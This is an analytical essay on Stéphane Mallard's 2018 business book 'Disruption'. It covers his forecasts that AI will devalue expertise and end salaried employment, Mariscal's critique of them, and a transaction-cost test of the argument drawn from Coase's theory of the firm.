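# Stéphane Mallard's "Disruption" (2018): artificial intelligence, the end of salaried work and human augmentation

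## The author, the book and its public reception, from 2018

*Disruption: intelligence artificielle, fin du salariat, humanité augmentée* ("Disruption: artificial intelligence, the end of salaried employment, augmented humanity") is a business essay by the French entrepreneur and speaker Stéphane Mallard, published by Dunod in 2018. Mallard forecasts that artificial intelligence will overtake even highly qualified people such as doctors and lawyers, and that salaried employment will die out, leaving people to sell their labour one task at a time. Mariscal (2019), in *« Libération » et « fin » du salariat*, quotes Mallard's term for this, *micro-intérim digital*, or digital micro-temping. Platforms similar to Uber and Airbnb would use artificial intelligence to assign the tasks. "Augmented humanity" in the subtitle refers to raising human abilities by technical, chemical or mental means.

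### The author

Mallard studied economics at the Université du Québec à Montréal and took a master's degree at Sciences Po, the Paris university best known for politics and the social sciences. According to *Stéphane Mallard*, a profile on the website of the booking agency A-Speakers, he also held several posts in digital transformation (reorganising a firm's work around software and data) at consulting, financial and technology firms. Neither the agency nor Dunod names these employers. In 2018, the year the book was published, he launched Casual Shake. A-Speakers does not explain what the business does, but DN Africa's *Stéphane Mallard announced the opportunities offered by the digital revolution* (2023), a promotional article, presents it as the business through which he gives his talks.

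He gives those talks in Europe and the United States. Dunod's author page, *Stéphane Mallard*, lists his audiences as companies, the general public and the *grandes écoles* (France's selective higher-education colleges). Neither Dunod nor A-Speakers mentions any research by him on artificial intelligence or labour markets. He writes from experience of digital projects inside firms, and now speaks to other firms about such projects. That gives him an interest in sounding urgent, but it has no bearing on whether his forecasts are right.

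### Salaried employment and subordination

The French word *salariat* has no exact English equivalent. Narrowly, it means working for a wage under an employment contract. French writers also use it for the social system that rests on that contract, including the minimum wage, dismissal rules, paid leave and unemployment insurance. An aircraft engineer and a supermarket cashier on the minimum wage are both *salariés*, so "salaried" here does not suggest office work and a monthly pay cheque, as it usually does in English.

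French law distinguishes a *salarié* from an independent contractor by whether the worker is subordinate to an employer. The Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and labour cases, gave the standard definition of subordination in a November 1996 ruling involving the bank Société Générale. It means working under the authority of an employer who has the power to give orders and instructions, check that the worker carries them out, and punish failures. Judges look for these powers in how the work is actually done, whatever the parties call their contract. A court may therefore find that a firm employs the drivers it calls "partners".

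"The end of the *salariat*" could mean that fewer people hold employment contracts or that fewer people take orders at work. Contracts could disappear without the orders disappearing too. A courier may have no employment contract and still follow an app's instructions all day, with a penalty for ignoring them. Mariscal, a researcher at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, based much of his criticism of Mallard on that possibility.

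### Two senses of "disruption"

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, brought the term "disruption" into business theory with *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), which sought to explain why well-run companies lose to newcomers with worse products. In his account, an established firm listens to its best customers and keeps improving its product for them, beyond what many ordinary buyers need. A newcomer then offers something simpler or cheaper to customers the established firm barely values. The established firm lets them go, which is sensible at the time because they bring in little profit. The newcomer improves its product until mainstream customers find it good enough, and by then the older firm has few other markets to turn to.

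This narrow theory excludes much of what people call disruption. In a 2015 *Harvard Business Review* article with Michael Raynor and Rory McDonald, Christensen concluded that Uber's taxi service was not disruptive under the theory because it had started in a well-served market, among people who already hired taxis. Mallard, by contrast, treats Uber as an emblem of the new economy.

Mallard uses "disruption" for any rapid overturning of a trade, a firm or a habit by digital technology. Mariscal quotes the rule from the book's second page, "Tout est disruptable et tout doit être disrupté" ("everything is disruptable and everything must be disrupted"), which combines a forecast with an instruction. There is some reason for the broad definition, since Mallard is concerned with occupations and personal habits as well as companies, and Christensen's theory is little help in predicting whether a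 lawyer will still have work. But it also makes the general claim very hard to test, because a firm or profession that survives for twenty years may still be disrupted later. The narrower forecasts, about employment contracts or particular professions, are easier to check.

Many others besides Mallard stretched the word "disruption". The State Library of Queensland's catalogue note on *The Disruption Dilemma*, by the economist Joshua Gans, describes it as a business buzzword that has got out of control. Gans returns to Christensen's original sense, a set of risks that established firms face. Advertising people were using the word even before Christensen. A legal notice from Pearson France (2016) records that the advertising network TBWA has owned "Disruption" as a trademark since 1992, with registrations in 36 territories covering consulting, books and training as well as advertising. The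 word had also reached French politics by May 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron told *Forbes* that he wanted France to be open to disruption. Mallard's readers had probably heard the term many times, in several different senses, before they opened the book.

### Publication and contents

Dunod's author page gives July 2019 as the publication date, under the heading "latest publication". The book cannot have first appeared then, because Mariscal's February 2019 paper already cites it, with page numbers, as a 2018 Dunod title. The July date must belong to a reissue or a new edition, but Dunod does not specify which or mention any change to the text.

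The publisher's sales page, Dunod's *Disruption*, sets out three parts and thirteen chapters. In translation they run as follows.

| Part | Chapters |
|---|---|
| Technological disruption | From the ubiquity to the omniscience of technology; Towards thought-controlled technologies; The artificial intelligence revolution; Intelligent assistants at your service |
| The disruption of reference points | The inevitable death of salaried employment; The four demands of disruption; Digital is Darwinian: read the signal!; Empathy and attention sweep away knowledge and expertise; Exponential acceleration: your new norm |
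| Disrupt yourself so that nobody disrupts you | Invert your HR beliefs; Think like an entrepreneur, not like an administrator; Your culture is killing you. Kill it.; Meditation, neuroscience and drugs: the disruptor's counterculture |

The first part is about machines. Its opening title presumably refers to a shift from computers that are everywhere to computers that know everything about their users, and the chapter on thought-controlled technologies probably covers devices that read brain signals, but both readings are based only on the titles. More is known about the chapter on intelligent assistants, because Mariscal cites several passages on the subject. Mallard means software that anticipates what a person wants and deals with companies on their behalf, which goes well beyond what the voice assistants of 2018 could do.

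The heading of the second part uses the French word *repères*, the landmarks by which people find their way, and salaried employment is the first of these. Although it features in the book's subtitle, it is the subject of only one of the thirteen chapter titles, which includes the word "inevitable". In the chapter on expertise, Mallard announces a reversal in what employers pay for, with knowledge losing value and the ability to care for and attend to other people gaining it. The last chapter title refers to exponential acceleration. In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so something that doubles each year is about a thousand times larger after ten years. Many technology writers use the word loosely for anything that speeds up, and it is unclear from the title which sense Mallard intends.

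The third part turns to advice, and three of its four chapter titles are in the imperative. Mariscal cites nothing after page 101, which is from a passage on digital micro-temping, so the chapter titles are the main public guide to this part of the book. Judging by them, the advice starts with a company's hiring and staff policies, moves on to its culture, and ends with the reader's own mind. The last title lists drugs with meditation and neuroscience, but Mallard may be either recommending drugs or describing what some technology entrepreneurs do. Only this title and that of the chapter on thought-controlled devices have an obvious link to human augmentation.

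In its summary, Dunod presents the book as a *livre engagé* (a book that takes a side) and tells readers they must "se disrupter soi-même pour ne pas disparaître" (disrupt themselves so as not to disappear). Dunod was openly selling a call to action, so it seems fair to attribute some of the force of the chapter titles to salesmanship.

### Sales, prize and press

A-Speakers, an agency that earns money by booking Mallard, calls him a best-selling author in France but gives no number of copies sold or place on a bestseller list. DN Africa calls him a "successful author", also without a figure. Dunod, which would know the number, makes no claim about sales on either of its pages. The book came out again in July 2019, at most about a year and a half after it first appeared, which may indicate steady demand or only a change of format or cover.

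The only distinction Dunod reports for the book is that the jury of the 2019 prize of the Académie des Sciences Commerciales "noticed" it (*ouvrage remarqué par le jury*). This academy, which dates from 1957, studies commerce and marketing and is separate from the Académie des sciences, the national academy of science. Université Lyon 3's *The impact of the crisis on management* (2021) describes a later round of the prize. In 2021 the academy selected around forty books and recognised four, including a collective work edited by the management professor Michel Kalika, who received a medal. HEC Paris' *Alain Bloch Publications Rewarded by the FNEGE*, about a professor emeritus of entrepreneurship there, also mentions the academy's medal.

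Dunod claims neither the prize nor a medal for Mallard. If the 2019 round resembled that of 2021, "noticed" could mean a place among several dozen selected titles, or an informal mention somewhat above that. Dunod does not name the winner or say how many other books the jury noticed. The mention is decent evidence that people with a professional interest in commerce found the book worth reading, but not that its forecasts were accurate. Nobody could have checked most of them in 2019.

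Dunod lists two pieces of press coverage. One is from *Le Dauphiné libéré*, a regional daily based in Grenoble, with the line "Les changements ont déjà commencé" (the changes have already begun). The other is from *William à midi*, a lunchtime talk show on the television channel C8, with a line saying roughly that the revolution touches everyone and that this is the good news. Both lines sound like Mallard talking about his subject, so they probably come from interviews, and neither contains a judgement of the book. Dunod quotes no review from a business newspaper or magazine, which is a little surprising for a business book, since publishers usually print any praise they can get.

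An academic, Mariscal, did read the book closely. He had been studying about fifty management and communication handbooks from 1981 to 2011, and he added *Disruption* to bring his analysis up to date. This implies that he saw the book as the newest in a long tradition of management advice.

### Later talks

Mallard has continued to give talks associated with the book. One marked the twentieth anniversary of the Occitanie Garonne branch of Réseau Entreprendre, a French association that supports people who start or take over companies. It took place in Toulouse on 7 December (the association's account omits the year), before 300 people, under the title "Entrepreneurs: the new tightrope walkers. Transform without losing your soul". Mallard told them that new technologies were forcing people to change how they understand work and business. He advised them to adopt the methods of the internet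 giants, which he called effective but counter-intuitive at first, and said that this would mean having to "think against yourselves".

He also told the audience of business founders that they were one step ahead, because entrepreneurs already live with flexibility. This is a friendlier version of the advice in the book's third part. The association's account includes nothing about the end of salaried employment. The agency A-Speakers also presents Mallard as cheerful, saying he believes that technology will bring a brighter future for everyone and that people can deal with the difficulties along the way. According to the agency, he often says that hearing him is "like reading 50 books within an hour".

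In November 2023 the fashion magazine DN Africa announced Mallard as a speaker at No Code Day in Paris, hosted by Creatio, whose software lets firms build applications and automate routine work without programming. The article credits him with more than 600 talks. If he gave them all after the start of 2018, he averaged about two a week, including during the pandemic. Much of the article translates Dunod's summary into English almost word for word, so it is weak evidence of what Mallard himself thought by then. Where it departs from the summary, its tone is milder. It describes artificial intelligence as possibly changing how people earn a living, whereas the 2018 chapter title refers to an inevitable death. It also recommends creativity, adaptability and critical thinking.

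ChatGPT had been public for eleven months by then, and millions of people were using something closer to Mallard's intelligent assistant than anything on sale in 2018. DN Africa does not mention ChatGPT, and neither it nor A-Speakers nor Réseau Entreprendre reports Mallard comparing his 2018 forecasts with what had happened since.

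## The argument of 2018: from intelligent assistants to the end of salaried work

In May 2023, about six months after the launch of ChatGPT, Mallard testified under oath before a French parliamentary inquiry into Uber. He said that people had laughed at his book's thesis in 2018 but now laughed much less. The transcript, in the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files* (2023), gives his reasoning in more detail than any passage Mariscal quotes. But he had spent the five years since the book giving talks about it, so he may have been defending a better argument than the one he first published. The evidence for the 2018 text itself is Mariscal's page references and the chapter titles.

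Mallard argues roughly that technology improves exponentially, so software will soon handle people's dealings with companies and do the work of highly trained professionals. Knowledge then loses its price. Platforms hand out work by the task, capable workers leave employment because they earn more outside it, and anyone who wants to keep up has to change.

### Exponential growth

It is unclear how the book supports its claim of exponential acceleration. Writers who make this claim usually rely on Moore's law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, about every two years in his 1975 version.

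Suppose a computer's performance starts at 1 and doubles every two years. After eight years it reaches 16. Someone who had seen only the first two years might expect it to gain one unit every two years, and would forecast 5. After twenty years the true figure is 1,024 and the forecast is 11. People who plan for constant gains therefore fall further behind each year, which is presumably why Mallard wants readers to treat acceleration as normal.

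The arithmetic is correct, but it is unclear what is doubling. Sixteen times as many transistors do not make a diagnosis sixteen times as accurate, and a program that is already right nine times in ten cannot double its score. Courts and hospitals also change their rules at their own pace. The exponential claim mostly affects when Mallard's forecasts would come true. Whether firms stop employing people depends on what employment costs them compared with the alternatives, and that could change even if technical progress is slow.

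### The assistant as customer

According to Mariscal, Mallard predicts on pages 4 and 32 that assistants will anticipate requests and answer creatively. He expects communication with them to be "directe, fluide, rapide, plaisante et surtout pertinente" (direct, fluid, quick, pleasant and above all relevant). On page 87, he predicts that the assistant will manage the customer's relations with companies, which will have to fight by every means to be noticed by it. It will end the relationship with companies that disappoint, and those companies will disappear "purement et simplement" (purely and simply).

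Home insurance shows how this could shift power away from brands. A customer might pay €300 a year to a well-known insurer while a company she has never heard of sells the same cover for €240. To save €60, she would have to find the second company, read its conditions and fill in forms, which might take two hours. Many people would not bother, so the well-known insurer can charge €60 more because of its name and its customers' reluctance to do the paperwork.

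An assistant can read every policy on the market and complete the forms with almost no effort from her, so the €60 is now worth having. Television advertising has no effect on the assistant's choice. If the new insurer is slow to settle a claim in March, the assistant can note the delay and move her again at renewal. Insurers therefore have to compete for her business every year on price and service.

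Price-comparison websites had already made part of this familiar by 2018. They also show its weak point, because many earn commissions from the companies they list. Whoever runs the assistant could likewise sell high places in its ranking. Power would then pass from brands to a technology firm, and customers would gain little. On page 87, Mallard appears to assume that the assistant will act in its user's interest.

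The passage is about companies and customers and does not by itself imply anything about jobs. The most natural connection to jobs is risk, because a firm whose customers can leave overnight does not know what it will sell next month but still owes its employees their wages. At the 2023 hearing, Mallard described salaried employment as an arrangement in which the firm bears the risk of changing demand while employees collect their pay without knowing how many orders the firm has. He added that firms were beginning to ask why they should carry that risk and to transfer it to independent workers.

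### Experts and the price of expertise

On page 84 Mallard extends the forecast to the most qualified occupations. Mariscal lists lawyers, doctors, university professors and even company heads. Mallard told the deputies that ordinary computing automates set procedures, whereas the algorithms of artificial intelligence gradually become intelligent. He said the public trains them without pay, since every action in a phone's navigation or banking app goes back to the platforms as data.

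Mallard also argued that artificial intelligence will lower the price of expertise, meaning the ability to apply knowledge to a case. In his view, it will turn expertise into a commodity, his term for anything that has become easy and cheap to get, as the internet did with knowledge. Of each euro a patient pays a doctor, he suggested, about 70 centimes buys medical expertise, 20 centimes buys a reassuring human relationship and 10 centimes pays for the legal right to prescribe. When software takes over the expertise and the diagnosis, the price falls to 30 centimes.

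On these figures, a €30 consultation would cost €9. Mallard offered the split as something one can imagine and gave no data for it. It fits awkwardly with the chapter title, which announces that empathy and attention sweep away knowledge and expertise. The human relationship is worth 20 centimes both before and after the change, and its share of the price rises from a fifth to two thirds only because the rest of the consultation becomes cheaper. A doctor would need more than three times as many patients to earn the same income, which would leave less time for each of them. The monetary value of empathy would rise only if patients paid more for it, and Mallard gave no reason to expect that.

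The 10 centimes for prescribing depend on the law, which requires a doctor's signature however good the software is. If parliament changed that rule, this part of the fee could disappear too.

Mallard's forecast covered his own trade and that of the deputies, who he expected would set goals and leave software to draft the policies. He said that one kind of work keeps a very high value, namely linking pieces of information, as in a scientific discovery or a new drug. But he soon added that the human way of processing information would become worthless. If both statements are right, the value of a new drug will go mainly to whoever owns the data and the algorithms.

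### Why firms employ people, and why they might stop

Mallard's case against the employment contract comes from a different branch of economics. In "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy each piece of work on the market. He answered that using the market has its own costs, because the buyer must find a supplier, agree terms and check the result. Economists now call these transaction costs. Employing people avoids many of them but brings the costs of organising and supervising staff, which Mallard calls coordination costs. A firm employs people where coordination is cheaper than repeated transactions.

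In Mallard's version of history, businesses once paid craftsmen by the task or the hour, then brought them into firms about a hundred years ago because that had become more profitable. In fact, factories employed wage workers well before then. Mallard argues that technology is now reversing that advantage, since platforms make it easy to find clients and professional tools that only companies could once afford are cheap. He describes a private-sector employee as economically "a margin", someone who produces more than he costs, and says a competent one can leave and keep that margin.

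Mallard claims that independent work pays better for both sides. This can be true only if the transaction costs of using an independent are lower than the costs of coordinating an employee. Suppose a marketing specialist's work is worth €500 a day to a company. As an employee, she costs €300 in pay and social contributions, plus €120 for management, office space and idle days, so the company keeps €80. As an independent, she charges €360, and the company spends €40 on finding her and checking her work. The company now keeps €100, and she receives €60 more than before. Their combined gain of €80 is the difference between the €120 in coordination costs and the €40 in transaction costs. If finding her and checking her work also cost €120, there would be no savings to share, and anything extra she earned would come out of the company's margin.

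The argument therefore depends on whether transaction costs really fall, and on who pays those that remain. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at Télécom Paris who testified alongside Mallard, told the inquiry that Uber drivers spend only 45% to 61% of their time driving. They spend the rest choosing slots, answering messages and guessing what the algorithm will do next, and Uber does not pay them for it. If the marketing specialist loses one day in five to unpaid work of this sort, her €360 falls to an average of €288, less than the company spent on her as an employee.

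Coordination may also become cheaper. Coase noted that the telephone and the telegraph tended to make firms larger, because they made it easier to organise people at a distance. Software that finds a freelancer can also plan an employee's week. Mallard's argument requires transaction costs to fall faster than coordination costs. In his testimony he asserted that they do, but gave no measurement. His main evidence was his claim that large, unnamed luxury-goods companies had stopped recruiting project managers and marketing staff and used only freelancers, because this was the only way to get the best.

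### Digital micro-temping

In *Disruption*, digital micro-temping replaces the contract (pp. 92, 101). People find work by building a reputation, which takes the place of a contract and a known employer. Mariscal reports that Mallard, on page 6, expects algorithms to make each worker's performance "directement mesurables et quantifiables" (directly measurable and quantifiable).

*Intérim* is the French word for agency temping, and the comparison is a little misleading. A French temp has an employment contract with the agency, which lends him to a client for a few weeks or months. In Mallard's system the assignments can be much shorter, and software replaces the agency but does not employ the workers. He told the deputies that each morning an algorithm might offer a worker a two-hour assignment at a stated price and a three-year one under a firm contract. Specialists would gather in a "swarm"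 for a job such as building an aircraft, each under a separate contract with the client, and then disperse.

This is easiest to believe for work that one person can finish and another can judge, such as a translation, and much harder to believe for building an aircraft. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz pointed out in 1972 that when two men lift a heavy load into a truck together, you can't tell from the total weight how much each contributed. They saw this as a reason for firms to exist, with someone in charge who watches the effort. An engineer's good decision may prevent a fault in a colleague's component years later, and it is hard to see how an algorithm would credit her for it.

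A reputation score also gives its designer great influence. Mallard told the inquiry that nobody would ever know how an artificial intelligence reaches its results, and that the public could ask only for its objective and its variables. If he is right, a worker could learn what the score is supposed to reward but might never learn why her own score had dropped.

The book presents Uber as an emblem of the new economy, but in 2023 Mallard insisted that "uberisation" had nothing to do with the end of salaried employment. He argued that Uber's drivers cannot set their prices and so do not take part in a real market. Casilli agreed with him about the prices. But in the system Mallard himself describes, an algorithm offers a worker a two-hour assignment "pour tel prix" (at such and such a price). Unless workers can set their price first, they do not take part in a real market by his standard either.

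### Two separate forecasts

The book's subtitle puts artificial intelligence and the end of salaried employment side by side, but the two forecasts rest on different reasoning, so evidence for one should not be treated as evidence for the other. The forecast about experts depends on what software can do compared with a trained person, while the forecast about salaried work depends on what it costs to hire people by the task compared with keeping them on staff.

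Artificial intelligence could replace experts without changing employment contracts. A hospital might buy diagnostic software, cut the number of specialists and employ more nurses on ordinary contracts to examine patients and explain the results. Many people would lose their profession, but salaried employment (the *salariat*) would continue.

Employment contracts could also disappear while experts remain as necessary as ever. Companies could close their legal departments if a platform found them a good tax lawyer in five minutes and handled the payment, even if no program could draft a sound legal opinion. Many French family doctors and most French lawyers already work for themselves, so Mallard's doctor can lose 70% of his fee without any employment contract ending.

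The two forecasts are even in tension. In his testimony, the people who gain by leaving employment are highly qualified independents who sell expensive services and set their own prices. They can do so because their expertise is scarce, but Mallard also says that expertise will soon be nearly worthless. He could reply that specialists will leave their employers first and lose their advantage later. That would be consistent, but it would make independence a much less attractive recommendation.

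### Employment as a sign of incompetence

Mallard argues that people stay in employment because they are attached to comfort, and that employees buy security by accepting a lower standard of living than a business owner's (pp. 91, 94). The idea that they buy security makes sense. Suppose an independent worker earns €4,000 in half of all months and €1,000 in the other half, an average of €2,500. Someone who takes a steady salary of €2,200 instead pays €300 a month for certainty, much as a homeowner pays for insurance.

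Mallard argues that salaried work also hurts employers, because employees are tempted to care more about their own comfort than about the company's success. A person who lives from one task to the next, in his view, shares the client's interests (p. 97). This is true of effort the client can see, but a worker who may never return has less reason to train a colleague or mention a problem that will surface next year.

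His harshest forecast follows from this. Mariscal quotes him as writing, on pages 94 and 95, that "être salarié sera synonyme d'incompétence" (being an employee will be synonymous with incompetence), and that the least competent workers will be the ones who look for salaried jobs. He repeated the claim to the deputies, calling it an absolute taboo that companies know about but hardly anyone discusses in public.

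Economists' model of adverse selection would produce this result. For example, an employer might have five workers whose output is worth €100, €150, €200, €250 and €300 a day. He cannot tell them apart, so he pays everyone the average, €200. If each could earn his full worth outside, the best two leave. The average among those who stay is €150, so the employer cuts the wage to €150, and the €200 worker leaves too. The average falls to €125, and the €150 worker follows. Only the least productive worker is still an employee, so anyone who meets an employee can guess that his ability is low.

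The process works only if the employer cannot tell which workers are good. Yet on page 6 Mallard expects algorithms to measure everybody's performance directly. An employer with those figures could pay the best worker close to €300 and keep him, so the departures would never start. Mallard admitted something similar in 2023 when he said that Google can afford to pay an artificial intelligence engineer more than the engineer would earn working alone. He limited this to companies with a monopoly in their sector, but it means some of the most capable people in the field he knows best would still be employees.

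He added further conditions at the hearing that soften the 2018 forecast. Independence pays for competent people whose trade is in demand, while less competent people do worse when they compete on platforms. Some of them are therefore right to prefer a salary, as is a gifted surgeon who has a mortgage and dislikes uncertainty. Her choice reflects her attitude to risk, and an employer would be wrong to take it for a lack of skill.

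### Changing oneself

"Disruption" moves from forecasts to advice, but neither Dunod nor Mariscal names the "four demands of disruption" or explains what it means to invert one's beliefs about human resources and think like an entrepreneur. Inverting one's beliefs could well mean looking for contractors first, since a company that recruits only employees will miss the best people if they no longer want a salary. This is a guess based on the argument of the earlier chapters.

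In a talk in Toulouse, Mallard said the new world would be one of "exceptional experience, fluidity and ease", and Réseau Entreprendre also reports him saying that everyone must work on their ability to make their own revolution. As an example of a method he admires, he told the deputies that Uber's technology was ordinary and that its advantage came from copying Amazon, which puts the customer at the centre and removes every obstacle between wanting something and getting it. A manager who thinks this way starts from what irritates the customer and works back to the organisation's habits, even when there are good reasons for them.

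The "augmented humanity" of the subtitle includes thought-controlled devices, which would let people control machines without hands or voice, and meditation and drugs, which would presumably serve to change concentration or mood. This may connect to the chapter on expertise. If attention to other people is what employers and clients will pay for, it makes sense to train one's attention, and meditation is a common way to try.

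At the hearing he described a more everyday form of augmentation. He said that people with cloud computing and artificial intelligence in their pockets regain power over themselves and can optimise every part of their lives if they wish. He called this the real meaning of uberisation, more than platforms and precarious workers. It requires only a phone, not an implant or a drug, and since anyone can buy the same phone, it gives nobody a lasting advantage over a competitor.

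## Criticism in 2019: does the end of salaried work free the worker?

Mallard presents the end of the employment contract as a way out of comfort, bureaucracy and dependence on an employer. Mariscal questioned that promise in a paper for a seminar on the future of work at the University of Liège in March 2019. He agrees that salaried employment could end in the near future, but does not believe that this would free anyone.

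Mariscal uses discourse analysis, which studies how texts present a subject, for instance whom the writers praise and what they treat as beyond dispute. This method can show what management writers promise, but not how people who work through platforms live. He reports no interviews with these workers and no figures on their pay. He describes his pages on the end of salaried employment as "programmatic", meaning an outline for later research, so his predictions deserve the same caution as Mallard's.

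### An old promise

Mariscal places the book in the tradition of neo-management, his term for management writing since the 1980s in which workers are expected to be autonomous and embrace change. Neo-management writers opposed Taylorism, the American engineer Frederick Taylor's system in which managers plan the work and workers carry out small, fixed pieces of it. In 1989 the consultants Hervé Sérieyx and Isabelle Orgogozo called for an end to "pyramidal" power and to an elite that keeps the purpose of the work to itself. Employees would control themselves and feel involved in decisions, but they would still have an employer, because these writers wanted to change the nature of subordination rather than abolish it.

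The sociologist Linhart (2011) argued in *Une précarisation subjective du travail ?* that personal targets and constant competition had often turned work into an ordeal that each person faces alone.

Mariscal finds the same moral vocabulary in the handbooks and in *Disruption*. The handbooks present new technology as inevitable, its opponents as conservatives or technophobes, and people who accept change as innovators, even "poets" or "artists". Mallard's contrast between the comfortable employee and the bold entrepreneur fits this pattern. It also reminds Mariscal of the libertarians of the late 1970s, who wanted private contracts to replace much of what the state does. Mariscal thinks Mallard only makes explicit what earlier writers implied, though he concedes that they look moderate beside Mallard.

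An old idea can still be right, and Mallard could answer that platforms have made practical what the writers of the 1980s could only advocate. Two of the "inevitable" changes Mariscal mentions, office computers and the internet, did arrive, but it is more doubtful that they brought the promised freedom. Martinez (2019), in *L’entreprise au centre de la construction sociale du salariat*, the general report on the Liège seminar, recalls that people were already announcing the end of the division of labour in the early 1990s, and argues that flatter hierarchies left power inside companies where it was. This history is a reason to doubt Mallard's claim that technology will free workers, but not his forecasts about the technology itself.

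### Orders without an employer

According to Mariscal, ending the employment contract would hide subordination, as he thinks Uber does, or move it elsewhere. In the workplace described in the 1980s handbooks, labour law still set limits from outside and negotiation set limits from inside. Mallard's system would remove both and leave a labour market run by algorithms. Workers would then compete as individuals and find it harder to resist together. Mariscal concludes that they would move from contractual subordination to "une subordination totale" (total subordination).

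Martinez explains that before modern labour law, worker and employer were in theory equal parties to a contract for services. Once the law recognised that the worker was subordinate, it could protect them, and unions could bargain on their behalf. An independent worker who relies on a single client is still dependent but loses that protection. If the company also uses subcontractors, temping agencies and franchisees, workers may not know whom to bargain with.

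In an interview with the French left-wing journal Contretemps, the sociologist Sophie Bernard described self-employed workers with one client as disguised employees. She added that companies increasingly expect their actual employees to behave as if they were self-employed.

Mallard's book implies a reply, that an independent worker can refuse a task and, being paid for results, has the same interests as the client. For some people this is a good answer. A translator with ten regular clients who loses one of them loses perhaps a tenth of her income, whereas an employee who falls out with his employer may lose all of his, so "total subordination" describes the translator's position poorly. But a courier who gets every order through one app can refuse only by giving up the money, and if refusals lower his score he may get fewer offers the next day. The number of realistic alternatives a worker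 has seems to matter more than what the contract is called.

Payment by results does less to support Mallard's case. It should mean that the client doesn't need to watch how the work is done, but Mallard also expects algorithms to measure everyone's performance, which gives the platform an employer's power to check. The interests of client and worker also align only partly. A client and a translator both want a good translation, but the client wants to pay less and the translator wants to earn more. Mariscal describes the supposed alignment as consumption, or even hunger, driving the workers while profit drives the owners. That is too harsh for a well-paid consultant, but closer to the truth for someone who works hard for the client because he needs the next task to pay the rent.

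### Founders and perfect communication

Mariscal also finds a paradox in the companies Mallard admires. The book attacks multinationals with thousands of employees as frozen by bureaucracy, but praises Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, who all built multinationals. Amazon's hiring weakens one possible defence, that Mallard admires these founders' methods and not the number of people they employ. The company had more than 600,000 employees in 2018, many of them in warehouses where output is easy to measure. It also ran Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for tiny online tasks, so it knew how to buy work by the piece. Its decision to hire on this scale anyway suggests that employing people was often cheaper at the time.

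His objection about language is more abstract. In the late 1940s the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon developed theories of control and communication for machines. In Shannon's model, a transmitter turns a message into a signal, which noise may distort before a receiver reconstructs the message. Warren Weaver then extended this model from telecommunications to human speech, and Mariscal found similar diagrams in the management handbooks. He thinks Mallard's fluid, relevant assistants revive the same dream of communication without misunderstanding.

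In human language, by contrast, receiving every word intact may not be enough to understand a message. If a manager asks "Could you look at this tonight?", whether it is a question or an order depends on what happens to people who say no. Mariscal notes that the 1982 Auroux law promoted employees' freedom of expression at work, and that management writers then tried to encourage open speech without weakening the boss's authority.

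Mariscal is wrong, however, to claim that an assistant can anticipate requests only by making conversation totally predictable. Language models estimate what a person probably means and cope well with vague or mistaken instructions. Mariscal expected such machines to arrive. He thought that an artificial intelligence might one day understand a person without error, but that the person would never understand it equally well. This part of his objection has held up better. Mallard's points about independence and payment by results do not help a worker who cannot find out why her score has dropped.

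### Other responses

Mariscal's paper appears to be the only scholarly work that discusses *Disruption* by name. Other critics addressed the same thesis without mentioning Mallard. *Le salariat*, a November 2018 article in *La Nouvelle Revue du Travail*, already described the story of declining wage employment as omnipresent. Martinez rejects even the part that Mariscal concedes. He argues that the share of people in salaried jobs is growing, including worldwide, but that these jobs have become less secure. He borrows from the sociologist Robert Castel, who wrote that the *salariat* had lost its "consistance" (solidity), not its importance.

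Trade unionists made a more political case. Boissy (2022), in *Aliénation 3.0*, a brochure for a federation of the French union CGT, contrasts the new thesis with Jeremy Rifkin's 1990s bestseller *The End of Work*. Rifkin at least hoped that automation would give people free time. Under the new thesis, according to Boissy, people keep working but lose the permanent contract, the 35-hour week and paid holidays. He calls it a prophecy meant to fulfil itself, since politicians who believe that the contract is dying may pass laws that weaken it. The CGT has an obvious interest in defending salaried employment, but the mechanism is plausible. Boissy's long bibliography does not include Mallard. CEPAG (2024), a Belgian adult-education centre, similarly complained that salaried employment had become a synonym for costs and even privileges.

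Mariscal returned to the subject in a book chapter (2024, *L’aiguillon de la fin*), arguing that since the financial crisis of 2007–2008 management writing has replaced the consensual language of participation with talk of disruption. He studied books that forecast the end of wage labour and a world in which empathy is the only valuable human skill. The abstract does not name the books, but the description fits Mallard's very well.

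### Testing the forecast with Coase's theory

None of these critics works out whether companies would save money by buying work one task at a time, but the economics behind Mallard's forecast allows a rough test. Coase's 1937 article examines the employment contract, in which an employee agrees to follow an employer's directions, within limits, in return for pay. This single contract replaces a long series of separate deals and lets the employer decide the details later.

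Suppose an employee costs a company €50,000 a year, including supervision, and completes 500 tasks, so each task costs €100. Freelancers on a platform charge €90 a task, or €45,000 a year, but the company must also bear the transaction costs. If these are €4 a task, the total is €47,000 and the platform is cheaper. At €10, the two options cost the same. At €20, about the price of twenty minutes of a manager's time, the platform costs €55,000 and employing someone is cheaper.

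Artificial intelligence could reduce that €20 considerably, which would support Mallard's argument. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents (programs that act for a user) may be able to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor work at very low cost. If an agent brought the €20 down to €3, the platform would cost €46,500 and the company would save €3,500 a year. The gain is not guaranteed, because applying for work would also take less effort, and a task that used to attract five applicants might attract two hundred, all with polished cover letters.

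Some tasks are also harder to hand over than others. Shahidi and colleagues note that a person selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things and struggle to list them. Inside companies, too, it is easier to specify a task like translating ten pages by Friday than one like keeping the biggest client happy.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a paper on accountability when AI agents and outside suppliers share the work, identifies a further cost: someone in the company must still evaluate the result and answer for it. A cheap legal opinion from a platform is of little use if nobody will defend it in court. *The Headless Firm* (2026) likewise predicts that transaction costs will fall unevenly and that companies will keep work together where it depends on complex internal records.

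These differences change the forecast. The company might have five such employees and find two fifths of their 2,500 tasks hard to specify. Software would then cut the transaction costs of a routine task to €3 but leave those of a difficult one at €25. On the platform, a routine task would cost €93 and a difficult one €115. The company would spend least by buying the 1,500 routine tasks outside and keeping two employees for the other 1,000, for a total of €239,500 instead of €250,000. Three of the five jobs would disappear, which is a drastic change, but salaried employment would survive. The two remaining employees would do the work that requires the most judgement, so it would be odd to take their salaried status as a sign of incompetence.

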